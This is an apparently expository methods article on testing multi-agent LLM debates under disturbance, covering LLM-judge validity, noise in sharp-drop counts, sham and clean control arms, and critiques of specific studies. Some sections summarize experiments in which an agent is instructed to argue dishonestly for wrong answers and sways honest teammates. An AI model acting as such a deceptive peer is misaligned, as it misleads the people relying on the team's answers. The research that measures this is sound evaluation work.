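The strategy goes last because models tend to give extra weight to instructions at the start and end of a long prompt. Searching by the longest words is a simple shortcut that can easily leave out a key word. If the planner anticipates the objection "Your veto would abandon neighboring communities during prolonged outages", the search would use every important word except "veto", which names the agent's policy.

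Masłowski and Chudziak compared the full system with two simpler ones:

| Condition | Private planning | Planner searches the doctrine | Speaker searches the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No planner | Yes |
| Planning only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | No |

Masłowski and Chudziak ran 30 debates for each combination of three scenarios and three conditions, 270 in total. A language model judged the quality of the arguments on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite its name, their Perturbation Rebound Rate counts sharp drops in this score, defined as falls of at least 0.20 between the turn before a shock and the turn at the shock. They also scored adherence to each agent's axioms.

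| Scenario | Condition | Mean quality | Debates with a sharp drop, out of 30 | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Baseline | 0.699 | 24 | 0.400 |
| Blackout | Planning only | 0.695 | 25 | 0.388 |
| Blackout | Full system | 0.830 | 0 | 0.397 |
| Biocontainment | Baseline | 0.692 | 26 | 0.330 |
| Biocontainment | Planning only | 0.676 | 24 | 0.327 |
| Biocontainment | Full system | 0.816 | 2 | 0.358 |
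| Orbital strike | Baseline | 0.693 | 25 | 0.327 |
| Orbital strike | Planning only | 0.694 | 23 | 0.273 |
| Orbital strike | Full system | 0.820 | 2 | 0.379 |

Overall, mean quality was 0.694 in the baseline and 0.822 in the full system. Sharp drops occurred in 75 of 90 baseline debates, 72 of 90 with planning only, and 4 of 90 with the full system.

Planning only was no better than the baseline, so Masłowski and Chudziak conclude that the doctrine behind the plan made the difference. That may be right, but unlike planning only, the full system lets the planner search the doctrine and stops the speaker from searching it. They also argue that a speaker gets confused when retrieved principles compete with a strategy in the same prompt, so removing the speaker's search could account for some of the gain. A fourth condition, in which both the planner and the speaker can search the doctrine,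 would separate the two changes.

### How good the judge was

To check the judge, Masłowski and Chudziak compared its scores with human ratings of 200 arguments. The correlation was 0.376, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the scores differed from the human ratings by 0.188 on average. Masłowski and Chudziak do not name the judge model or print its prompt.

The 200 arguments came from two collections on general topics: the 30,497 arguments introduced in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), and Webis-ArgQuality-20. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 models on Webis-ArgQuality-20. The best model reached correlations of 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the type of correlation, so a result of 0.376 is ordinary for this task. Some of the disagreement is probably human error, because only one crowdworker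 compared each pair of arguments in Webis-ArgQuality-20. But none of the 200 arguments came from a crisis debate or followed a shock.

Random error in the judge's scores would largely average out over 90 debates per condition, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in mean quality, but a consistent preference for one kind of text could. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models' ratings of 631 debate speeches with human ratings, using 15 people per speech. The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did, but scored some kinds far more harshly. One gave speeches by human experts about 4 points out of 5, as people did, but gave those by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A judge like that could exaggerate a small difference between two debating systems.

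Such errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. The full KG-CFR system follows a plan when it writes, which may give its messages a structure the judge scores highly, whether or not the argument is better. Human ratings from each condition would show whether this happened.

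### Noise in the sharp drops

A sharp drop is more exposed to noise than an average, because it depends on just two scores. Let q₁ be the true quality before the shock, q₂ the true quality at the shock, and e₁ and e₂ the judge's errors. Then

measured change = (q₂ − q₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

If the errors in two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores is noisier than either score alone, with an error standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ.

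For a worst case, suppose that the whole average error of 0.188 is random and follows a bell curve. Then σ is about 0.24, and the measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.33. An agent whose quality never changed would still appear to drop by 0.20 or more at 27% of shocks. The chance of at least one false drop, 1 − (1 − 0.27)ⁿ, rises with the number of shocks n:

| Shocks in the debate | Chance of at least one false drop |
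|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 72% |

With four shocks, noise alone would make 72% of perfectly steady debates look damaged. The judge found sharp drops in 83% of the baseline debates, which is not much more.

This calculation almost certainly overstates the noise. A judge that is always 0.15 too harsh has a large average error, but subtracting one of its scores from another removes that error. Judges can differ greatly in harshness. Sunkavalli's 12 judges had similar correlations with human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The 0.188 also includes errors by the human raters.

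Masłowski and Chudziak also have a good reply. They argue that noise affects all conditions equally, and the full system had a sharp drop in only 4 of 90 debates, compared with about 65 expected in the worst case. If all four drops were false and each debate had four shocks, the chance of a false drop would be about 1.1% per shock, and σ would be about 0.06. Noise of that size would account for only about 4 of the 75 baseline drops.

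The reply holds only if the noise is equal, which nobody has checked. Messages written to a plan may resemble one another, and a judge may score similar messages more consistently. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave the same texts to the same judges three times and found that how consistently they scored depended on the criterion. Two of the three judges were fairly consistent on the coherence of summaries but very inconsistent on fluency. When choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

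Noise in a judge's scores doesn't always follow a bell curve either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored 312 outputs three times each. The median gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same output was 0, but the largest was 25 points. A count of sharp drops picks up rare jumps like these.

Repeat scoring would settle much of this. The judge would score the turns before and at each shock several times, for example ten, in separate requests. The spread of the scores would show whether noise was equal across the three conditions, and the averages would show how many of the 75 drops were real changes in the judge's assessment. Averaging ten scores would reduce the random error to about a third of that in a single score.

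Repeating the scoring would not show whether people see the same drops. Sunkavalli found that it made the results more stable but no more accurate. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. The only human check on the crisis debates covered just 15 of them. Two experts, who did not know which condition each debate came from, read them and agreed with the judge about severe failures, with no false alarms. Even if all 15 debates could have produced a false alarm, finding none would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

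### Adherence, time and the degradation index

Averaged over the scenarios, the full system raised quality by 0.128 over the baseline but adherence to doctrine by only 0.026. Adherence fell slightly in the blackout scenario (from 0.400 to 0.397) and rose by 0.028 in the biocontainment scenario and 0.052 in the orbital strike. The agents apparently became much better at arguing but only a little better at defending their own policies. Adherence should have been one of the main results, since the test was meant to show whether agents stay true to a doctrine.

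The full system's advantage in quality also shrank in later turns, after more shocks. The statistical model estimates the overall advantage at 0.100 for clarity, 0.123 for cogency and 0.142 for relevance, with slopes over time of −0.052, −0.063 and −0.062, respectively.

Masłowski and Chudziak describe the full system's quality as a stable plateau, which could be true only if the baseline was catching up. But they also say that the baseline gradually became more repetitive, and a declining baseline would have widened the gap with a steady system.

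Their degradation index is harder still to interpret. The formula is

D = SR − DIS

where SR measures repetition, DIS is a score they call interaction decay, and both are on a common scale. A higher D should mean a worse debate. It was 1.09 higher in the full system than in the baseline, yet Masłowski and Chudziak treat the increase as a sign that agents were more firmly anchored in their axioms. This contradicts their own definition.

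The second component's name is also confusing, because subtracting decay makes a more decayed debate look better. The formula makes sense if DIS actually measures healthy interaction, but the result is then bad for the full system. DIS was between 0.61 and 0.63 there, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 in the baseline. Subtracting a larger number should have lowered the index, so repetition must have increased by even more. Alternatively, the program may have added the two components instead of subtracting one. The paper does not report repetition separately, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

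### A judge that counted quotations as errors

A judge that scores consistently can still measure the wrong thing. Like a keyword count, it may treat mentioning a false claim as asserting it, and penalize the agent that exposed the claim. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same mistake in content moderation, where a program can flag a post as misinformation when the post quotes a false claim about vaccines to correct it.

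Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this error in his own research. Three agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and an advisor. He gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, the advisor weather for the wrong month, and the planner an incomplete itinerary. The agents exchanged no messages in some trials and broadcast every message to one another in others. One set of agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a second set ran on Llama 3.3.

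A judge based on GPT-4o mini checked eight messages per trial against six facts: destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and length of trip. It was told to flag any incompatible statement. The share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with broadcasting. This looked like contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. The first public version of the paper, from June 2026, had made the same claim based on earlier runs.

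When Rodrigues read the messages, however, most of the agents seemed to be reporting the error instead of adopting it. He wrote an analysis plan and then had three judges from different companies label every fact in 1,832 saved messages. The judges could not see the condition, the agents' model or any earlier label. In the trolley debate, if the utilitarian falsely claims that only three people are on the main track, his four labels would apply to the Kantian's reply like this:

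| Label | Invented reply by the Kantian |
|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | "With only three people on the main track, the case for the lever is even weaker." |
| Attributed | "My opponent now says there are three people, but the moderator told us five." |
| Asserted correct | "Five people will die, and the bystander still may not pull the lever." |
| Absent | "Nobody may treat another person merely as a means." |

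If a message fits more than one label, the judge uses the first that applies. So if an agent relies on a false claim anywhere in its message, the judge labels the message as relying on that claim, even if the message also states the truth.

The labels make it possible to split the original score. For one fact in one message, let A = 1 if the agent asserts a wrong value, and T = 1 if it only attributes one to someone else. Otherwise each is 0. A judge that flags any wrong value records M = 1 in both cases. Since no fact gets two labels,

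M = A + T

Averaging over all facts and messages gives the same relation between the rates:

mention rate = asserted rate + attributed rate

The relation also holds for the change between two conditions, because each rate is just subtracted from its counterpart. The majority labels for the Claude Haiku agents were:

| Rate | No messages | Broadcasting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | 0.1250 | 0.1042 | −0.0208 |
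| Attributed only | 0.1483 | 0.3688 | +0.2204 |
| Any mention | 0.2733 | 0.4729 | +0.1996 |

The new judges largely reproduced the original increase when Rodrigues counted mentions, but it disappeared when he counted assertions. The 95% confidence interval for the change in assertions ran from −0.0458 to +0.0041, so the data don't establish a decrease either. Under broadcasting, the planner and the advisor wrote 50 messages. They attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source in 49 of them and gave the correct destination in the other.

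Rodrigues also shows why more communication produces this bias. Suppose agents write a share w of the messages, encounter a false claim with probability e, and then report it without adopting it with probability β. For a single fact, the attributed rate rises by

w × e × β

If the Kantian writes half the turns, always reads the utilitarian's false claim and disputes it in 80% of its replies, the mention rate rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, even though the Kantian has asserted nothing false. A perturbation test that compares disturbed with clean runs has the same problem, because agents have a false claim to discuss only in the disturbed runs.

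In the travel experiment, the planner and advisor wrote five of every eight messages, and the booking agent's error affected two of the six facts. The planner and advisor could therefore add at most 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208 to the mention rate, and they added 0.204 without adopting the error. Broadcasting slightly improved the booking agent's behavior. The agent asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its messages without communication and in 80% with it, and it reported the conflict in the other 20%. A mention count doesn't reflect this improvement because the wrong city still appears in the messages that report the conflict.

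Rodrigues compared teams with and without injected errors to check that the asserted score could change at all. The score was 0.12 higher with injected errors, but 97% of this difference came from the booking agent, which had instructions to state wrong values. The check therefore doesn't show that the judges would detect a planner quietly adopting another agent's mistake.

The most important limit is that no person has labeled the messages yet, though Rodrigues set aside 120 for a human annotator. The three judges agreed well with one another, but they could all be making the same mistakes. The main result also depends on only 10 trials with broadcasting, in one system with hand-written scenarios. With Llama agents, the planner and advisor asserted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 messages. Rodrigues cannot re-score the runs behind the paper's first version because he saved only the judge's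 summaries. He has withdrawn the contamination claim.

In November 2026, he ran 40 more trials per condition, with two Claude models as judges. Assertions fell by 0.0505 when he counted only those both judges flagged, and rose by 0.0161 when he counted those either flagged. Broadcasting may therefore have caused a small increase in real errors, depending on how strict the judging is. The rise in attributed errors was much more robust, and remained even after he removed the instructions that invited agents to report conflicts.

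### Validating a judge on disturbed debates

A tester can check a judge in seven steps, most of them before the main scoring:

1. **Fix the definitions.** Write down the criteria, the size of a sharp drop, and the difference between asserting and attributing a claim. Save every full message, so that someone can score it again later.
2. **Collect human labels.** Take turns from before and after the injection in every condition, including some the judge flagged and some it did not. At least two people who know the doctrines should label them without seeing the condition. In Sunkavalli's essay experiments, 30 to 100 human-scored examples were enough to correct most of the correctable error.
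3. **Plant known changes.** Alter a Kantian turn so that it counts lives, and check that its score falls. Reword another without changing its meaning, and check that its score stays put. *MAWILE* (2026) presents a tool for such tests. In its experiments, accurate judges were often better at noticing meaningful damage, but not necessarily at ignoring irrelevant changes. For debates, the planted turns should include one that quotes a false claim to reject it and one that quietly adopts it.
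4. **Measure the noise.** Score the sample several times in separate requests and calculate the spread for each condition. If a debate has four shocks and the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold for a sharp drop should be at least 3.2 times the standard deviation of a single score. This keeps false drops to about 5% of steady debates.
5. **Count unreadable replies.** Treat them as missing. With one version of Rodrigues's prompt, 442 of 648 replies from a judge contained at least one label that the program could not read. Counting these as "not flagged" turned an increase in mentions into an apparent decrease.
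6. **Watch for updates.** Use one version of the judge throughout, and re-score a fixed set of turns regularly. One model update lowered Sunkavalli's essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study reliably.
7. **Correct each condition separately.** Use the human labels to find out how often the judge catches real failures and how often it clears sound turns or debates.

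The last step needs two numbers from each condition. Let q₁ be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and q₀ the share of sound cases that it clears. If the judge reports a failure rate of p, the corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose 20% of debates actually drop sharply in both the baseline and a new system, and the judge detects 90% of those drops. It correctly reports no drop in 90% of the new system's steady debates, but in only 50% of the baseline's. It will then report drops in 26% of the new system's debates and 58% of the baseline's. If the tester corrects each system's rate using that system's own error rates, both return to 20%. If the tester applies the new system's error rates to both, the baseline's corrected rate is 60%, and the false difference between the systems grows from 32 to 40 percentage points.

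*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops such corrections and their confidence intervals. Fiedler warns that they become unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In that case the judge can hardly tell failures from sound debates, and the tester should rely on the human labels or make a weaker claim.

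## Comparing disturbed debates with undisturbed ones

Even a perfect judge can show only that a debate got worse after a perturbation, not that the perturbation caused the decline. The debate might have worsened anyway, since *Stay Focused* found that many debates drift without any disturbance. A model may change its answer simply because it gets another turn. The injected text also lengthens the prompt, which can affect a model regardless of the text's content.

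Agents can change many of their answers just because they get a second chance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o agents their own earlier answers to multiple-choice questions and had them answer again without seeing any other agent's work. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, they changed 37.0% of their answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when the prompt told them to answer again and 16.7% when it told them to reconsider. A moderator who interrupts a debate with a new fact is probably inviting the debaters to reconsider.

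Longer prompts can cause failures that look like bad reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) first limited each agent's reply to 350 tokens. After reading other agents' reasoning, agents running on Ministral-3-8B wrote so much that by the third round 82.2% of their replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Debate seemed 26.3 percentage points less accurate than letting the agents revise alone, but the gap fell to 3.3 points when the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens.

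### Branching from a saved debate

The remedy is to continue the same debate in several ways from just before the injection. An arm is a group of runs that get the same treatment.

1. Run the debate up to the injection point. Save everything the program needs to continue it, including the transcript, the private notes, the turn order, the model version and the settings.
2. Make several copies of the saved debate.
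3. Continue some copies with the perturbation. These form the disturbed arm.
4. Continue others with nothing added. These are the clean runs.
5. Continue the rest with harmless text of the same length, in the same place and from the same apparent speaker. These form the sham arm.
6. Score the same later turns in every copy, without showing the judge which arm a copy belongs to, and average the scores within each arm.
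7. Repeat the procedure from other saved debates.

Each arm needs more than one copy, because the same saved debate can continue in different ways. Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests three times with the model's randomness set to its minimum, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. Repeating the procedure from other debates also matters, because all the copies share one starting point. If the Kantian agent was already wavering at turn 3 of the saved debate, the result may not hold for a Kantian that started firmly.

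Good sham text resembles the perturbation in everything except relevance. In the trolley debate, the moderator could announce that the person on the side track collects stamps and that six new ones will arrive this week. If the perturbation is a question, the sham should also be a question, such as whether the color of the trolley matters, because debaters will usually answer a question but may ignore a statement about stamps.

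| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Disturbed minus clean | The whole effect of the perturbation, including the interruption and the extra text |
| Sham minus clean | The effect of the interruption and the extra text |
| Disturbed minus sham | The effect of the perturbation's content |

To find out what the other agents contribute, a tester can add a self-reflection arm, in which each agent revises its last answer without reading anyone else's. This arm suits questions that have a correct answer better than debates between doctrines, where an agent working alone has no opponent to rebut.

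*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) replays 121 saved cases in which an agent accepted another agent's proposal, to test whether the proposal still affects what the agent does when its stance stays fixed.

### Calculating the effect

A tester who runs separate debates instead of branches will usually find that the arms start from different scores. The difference-in-differences formula allows for this by comparing changes:

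effect = (disturbed after − disturbed before) − (clean after − clean before)

Suppose doctrinal accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60 in the disturbed debates and from 0.88 to 0.80 in the clean ones. Then

effect = (0.60 − 0.90) − (0.80 − 0.88) = −0.30 + 0.08 = −0.22

A before-and-after score would have blamed the perturbation for a fall of 0.30, although 0.08 of that would probably have happened anyway.

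If accuracy in a sham arm falls from 0.89 to 0.75, the tester can split the effect into two parts. This drop of 0.14 is 0.06 larger than the drop in the clean debates, so the interruption and extra text account for a drop of 0.06. Accuracy in the disturbed debates falls by 0.16 more than in the sham debates, and this difference is the estimated effect of the content.

The formula assumes that without the perturbation, the disturbed debates would have changed by the same amount as the clean ones. Assigning debates to the arms at random makes this assumption reasonable. The assumption is less reasonable when the arms start with very different accuracies, since debates that start with an accuracy of 0.05 cannot fall by 0.08.

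Branches avoid this problem because they share a starting point. The earlier score is the same in every arm and cancels out, so the effect is the difference between the later scores. Having the judge score the shared turns separately for each arm would only add the judge's random errors.

### What other agents add

Hao and colleagues used matched arms to separate the effect of answering again from the effects of seeing other agents' answers and reasoning. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 exam questions independently. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate requests, all starting from its own first answer. One request contained nothing from the other agents, one included their answers, and one included their answers and reasoning.

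| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Agents' accuracy on disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Its own answer again | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Others' answers | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

In the full debate, agents changed half of their disputed answers and improved by 9 points. Comparing this with agents revising alone showed that more than half of the improvement also occurred without debate. Relative to revising alone, debate had no net effect on the majority's accuracy, since it corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens.

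Averages understate the influence of other agents, who can prevent changes as well as cause them. Seeing the others' answers raised the share of changed answers by about 10 percentage points, or 513 answers. This is the difference between the 1,094 answers that changed only when the agent saw the others' answers and the 581 that changed only when it did not.

Not all of these differences are due to the other agents. Hao and colleagues count an answer as conformity if the agent kept it when revising alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. By this definition, agents conformed in 29.3% of the cases where they could have. But each arm had only one copy. An agent with a 30% chance of changing its answer on any request would, by chance alone, keep it when revising alone and change it after seeing another agent's answer 21% of the time, and some of those changes would happen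 to match the other agent's answer. Several copies per arm could be used to estimate how often each agent changes its answer by chance.

Newer models differ widely in how often they change their answers when given a second chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed answers when revising alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see the other agents' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. A study that compared only its answers before and after the exchange might have attributed the changes to the other agents.

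### Testing the sham

Text that should be harmless can still change answers. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave an agent a correct starting answer and one other agent's wrong answer. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o was likely to be suggestible, so the rates of changed answers are higher than in ordinary debates.

| Form of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
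|---|---|---|---|
| With a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often the model adopted the wrong answer. Adding about 130 tokens of generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt it and DeepSeek less likely, so a tester cannot assume that a sham will affect one model the way it affects another. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with the plausible explanation than with the generic text.

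Bertalanič and Fortuna used a sham arm in full debates. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate arm, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning. In the sham arm, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the self-correction arm, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The table shows the accuracy of each team's vote after the last revision.

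| Task | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with large numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Difficult exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

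On arithmetic, self-correction raised the Qwen team's accuracy to 61.0%, more than debate did. Without the other two arms, debate would have looked like a great success, since a single agent got only 25.6% right on its first attempt. Voting can't explain debate's gain, because at least one of the ten agents had the right answer to only 39.7% of the problems in the first round, and no vote on those answers could have done better.

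The sham arm also helps explain Ministral's collapse on arithmetic. Compared with self-correction, Ministral scored 27.6 points lower after debate and 17.0 points lower after reading unrelated reasoning. So well over half of the drop came with any added reasoning, and the remaining 10.6 points came from reading reasoning about the same problem.

That division is only approximate because the sham differed in length from the debate and was not completely inert. Qwen's arithmetic prompts contained about 30% fewer tokens in the sham arm than in the debate arm, and Ministral's about 8% fewer. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that reasoning about another problem may demonstrate a useful method of calculation, which could be why Qwen did better with the sham than on its own. They suggest random tokens or shuffled sentences as a stricter control, though neither would closely resemble a moderator's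 fluent announcement.

Debate did not do clearly worse than self-correction in every test. For Llama, neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the randomness of Qwen's replies, debate scored 61.7% on the exam questions and self-correction 60.0%, a difference that could also be due to chance. With a larger Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, debate still did worse on arithmetic, scoring 58.6% compared with 63.0% for self-correction.

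### Whether mixed teams help

A team of different models might be better at catching mistakes, since its members are less likely to make the same ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a majority vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate improved accuracy in 6 of 21 comparisons for mixed teams and 3 of 9 for teams of identical models, so mixing models made little difference to how often debate helped.

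The results also depended on the task. A team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on exam questions and 3.4 on grade-school mathematics but lost 1.2 on common-sense questions. A team of two Mistral agents and one Llama agent lost 12.0 points on the exam questions. Wynn and colleagues did not test agents that revised their own answers alone, so some of these gains and losses might have occurred without any exchange between the agents.

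Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran a more closely matched comparison. They started with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a different model. In some teams the new model was honest, and in others it was told to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of the original model's agents before and after four rounds of revision. Its last column applies the difference-in-differences formula, with the team of identical models as the comparison.

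| Original model and task | Newcomer | Before | After | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | None | 44.3% | 41.8% | |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 71.1% | +29.8 points |
| | Dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 21.8% | −19.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | None | 75.8% | 74.8% | |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 81.4% | +6.5 points |
| | Dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 74.5% | −1.0 points |
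| Llama 1B, grade-school mathematics | None | 41.8% | 40.1% | |
| | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.5% | 43.7% | +2.9 points |
| | Dishonest Gemma 2B | 42.2% | 33.2% | −7.3 points |

The honest newcomers clearly helped, at least on questions with checkable answers. But the biggest gain came when gpt-oss-120b joined two models that were much weaker at math, so the gain may reflect the newcomer's ability more than its difference from them. Testing a newcomer from another model family with the same accuracy as the original model would separate these two explanations.

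Nilayam and colleagues also show that a count of lost answers can mislead without a clean arm for comparison. They calculated the flip rate, which is the share of questions all honest agents answered correctly at first that at least one of them ended up getting wrong. On hard mathematics, the flip rate was 9.1% with a dishonest copy of GPT-4.1 on the team and 8.7% in the clean team, so the dishonest agent seems to explain little of it. On university-level science problems, it was 7.3% with the dishonest copy and 0.4% without it, so nearly all of those flips seem to come from the attack.

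The flip rates are not perfectly comparable, because a clean team has three honest agents that could err and a contaminated team has only two. But a direct comparison of the same agents on hard mathematics supports the conclusion. In 27 cases, an agent that started with the correct answer lost it late in the debate only when the dishonest copy was present, and in 28 cases only when the copy was absent.

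When Nilayam and colleagues kept the dishonest copy but replaced one honest agent with gpt-oss-120b, flip rates fell in every case. With Llama-3.1-70B they fell from 30.8% to 6.1%, and with GPT-4.1 they fell from 9.1% to 5.4% in mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% in science. They describe the new agent as a defense, but these rates include its own answers, so part of the improvement may come from counting an agent that rarely gives up a correct answer. Measuring flips only in the remaining original honest agent would show how much the new agent protected it.

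A less accurate agent can also sway the others in a mixed team. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast diagnosed plants from images and, whenever they changed a verdict, named the agent that had persuaded them. Qwen-VL credited GPT-4.1 882 times and Grok 324 times, even though Grok was among the least accurate of the three and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. An agent's account of why it changed its verdict may be wrong, but a tester should at least check whether the agent that changes its verdict least often is swaying the rest of a mixed team.

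### Whether more agents or rounds help

More agents help if they bring more correct answers. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which a GPT-4o agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it when revising alone. They then showed it four other answers, changing only how many of them were correct. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none was correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. They used the answer key to choose which answers to show, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would see correct answers in a debate. In their main experiment, almost half of the agents with a stable wrong answer had no teammate with the right one.

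On 60 science questions, agents in teams of three were 3.4 points more accurate after reading one another's reasoning than after revising alone, and agents in teams of eleven were 13.0 points more accurate. The advantage did not grow steadily between those sizes, and 60 questions are too few to establish a trend. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the team at ten but varied how many others each agent read. Reading two, four or nine made little difference to accuracy, and none of these arrangements beat self-correction.

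The case for more rounds depends on whether the added information is true. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one debater defend a passage and another defend the answer the model would have given without it, and a judge decided between them. Some passages were correct, and others contained an altered fact.

| Model | Correct passage, 1 round | Correct passage, 5 rounds | Altered passage, 1 round | Altered passage, 5 rounds |
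|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% |

Longer debates made the judges more willing to believe any passage, whether correct or altered. With only the altered passages, this would have looked like a decline in their ability to spot falsehoods. When half of the passages were false, the judges were still more accurate overall with the longer, five-round debates. The longer debate would be worse only if more than about 59% of passages were false for Claude Sonnet 3.7, or more than about 68% for GPT-4o. The altered facts were present from the start, so the results do not show how a debate recovers from a disturbance halfway through.

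A dishonest agent can do more damage as a debate continues. In the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-70B agents fell from 43.7% to 34.2% after one revision, 24.4% after two and 21.6% after three, then leveled off. Nearly all of the benefit from an honest newcomer came by the first revision. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one persuasive adversarial agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10% to 40%, and that adding agents or rounds did not reliably prevent this. Letting the adversarial agent look up supporting material could make it more convincing, even when the material was poor.

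Extra rounds of debate may also have almost no effect. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Qwen2.5-72B agents predicting the effects of policies had changed only 4% of their first answers after 20 rounds, and their accuracy stayed level. Agents that broadcast messages to everyone changed 17% of their answers and became slightly less accurate.

Most of these findings come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and there are few repeats on newer models. Those by Hao and colleagues show that, even without other agents, how often a model changes its answer varies sixfold between models. A tester therefore needs clean and sham arms for the model under test, and should run them again after switching models.

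### The Warsaw studies without a clean arm

Neither Warsaw study has an undisturbed arm. Their comparisons between systems are still informative, but they cannot show how much harm the disturbances did.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| HDE's mixed teams kept to the listed topics and the virtue ethicists did not | Yes, as a description of six disturbed debates |
| Mixed teams withstand disturbance better | No |
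| Identity-grounded retrieval increased the use of doctrinal vocabulary | Yes, in disturbed debates |
| The full crisis system argued better than the baseline under shocks | Yes, if the judge treated both fairly |
| Shocks caused the baseline's sharp drops | No |
| The full crisis system is more resilient to shocks | No |

A claim that one system is more resilient than another needs undisturbed runs of both:

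difference in resilience = (system A disturbed − system A clean) − (system B disturbed − system B clean)

Under shocks, the full crisis system's mean quality was 0.822 and the baseline's was 0.694. The published results don't show whether this gap reflects greater resilience or better debating in general. If the two systems would have scored 0.83 and 0.70 without shocks, each lost less than 0.01 to them, and the full system is simply the better debater. If the baseline would have scored 0.82 without shocks, it lost 0.126 to them, and the claim that the full system is more resilient is right.

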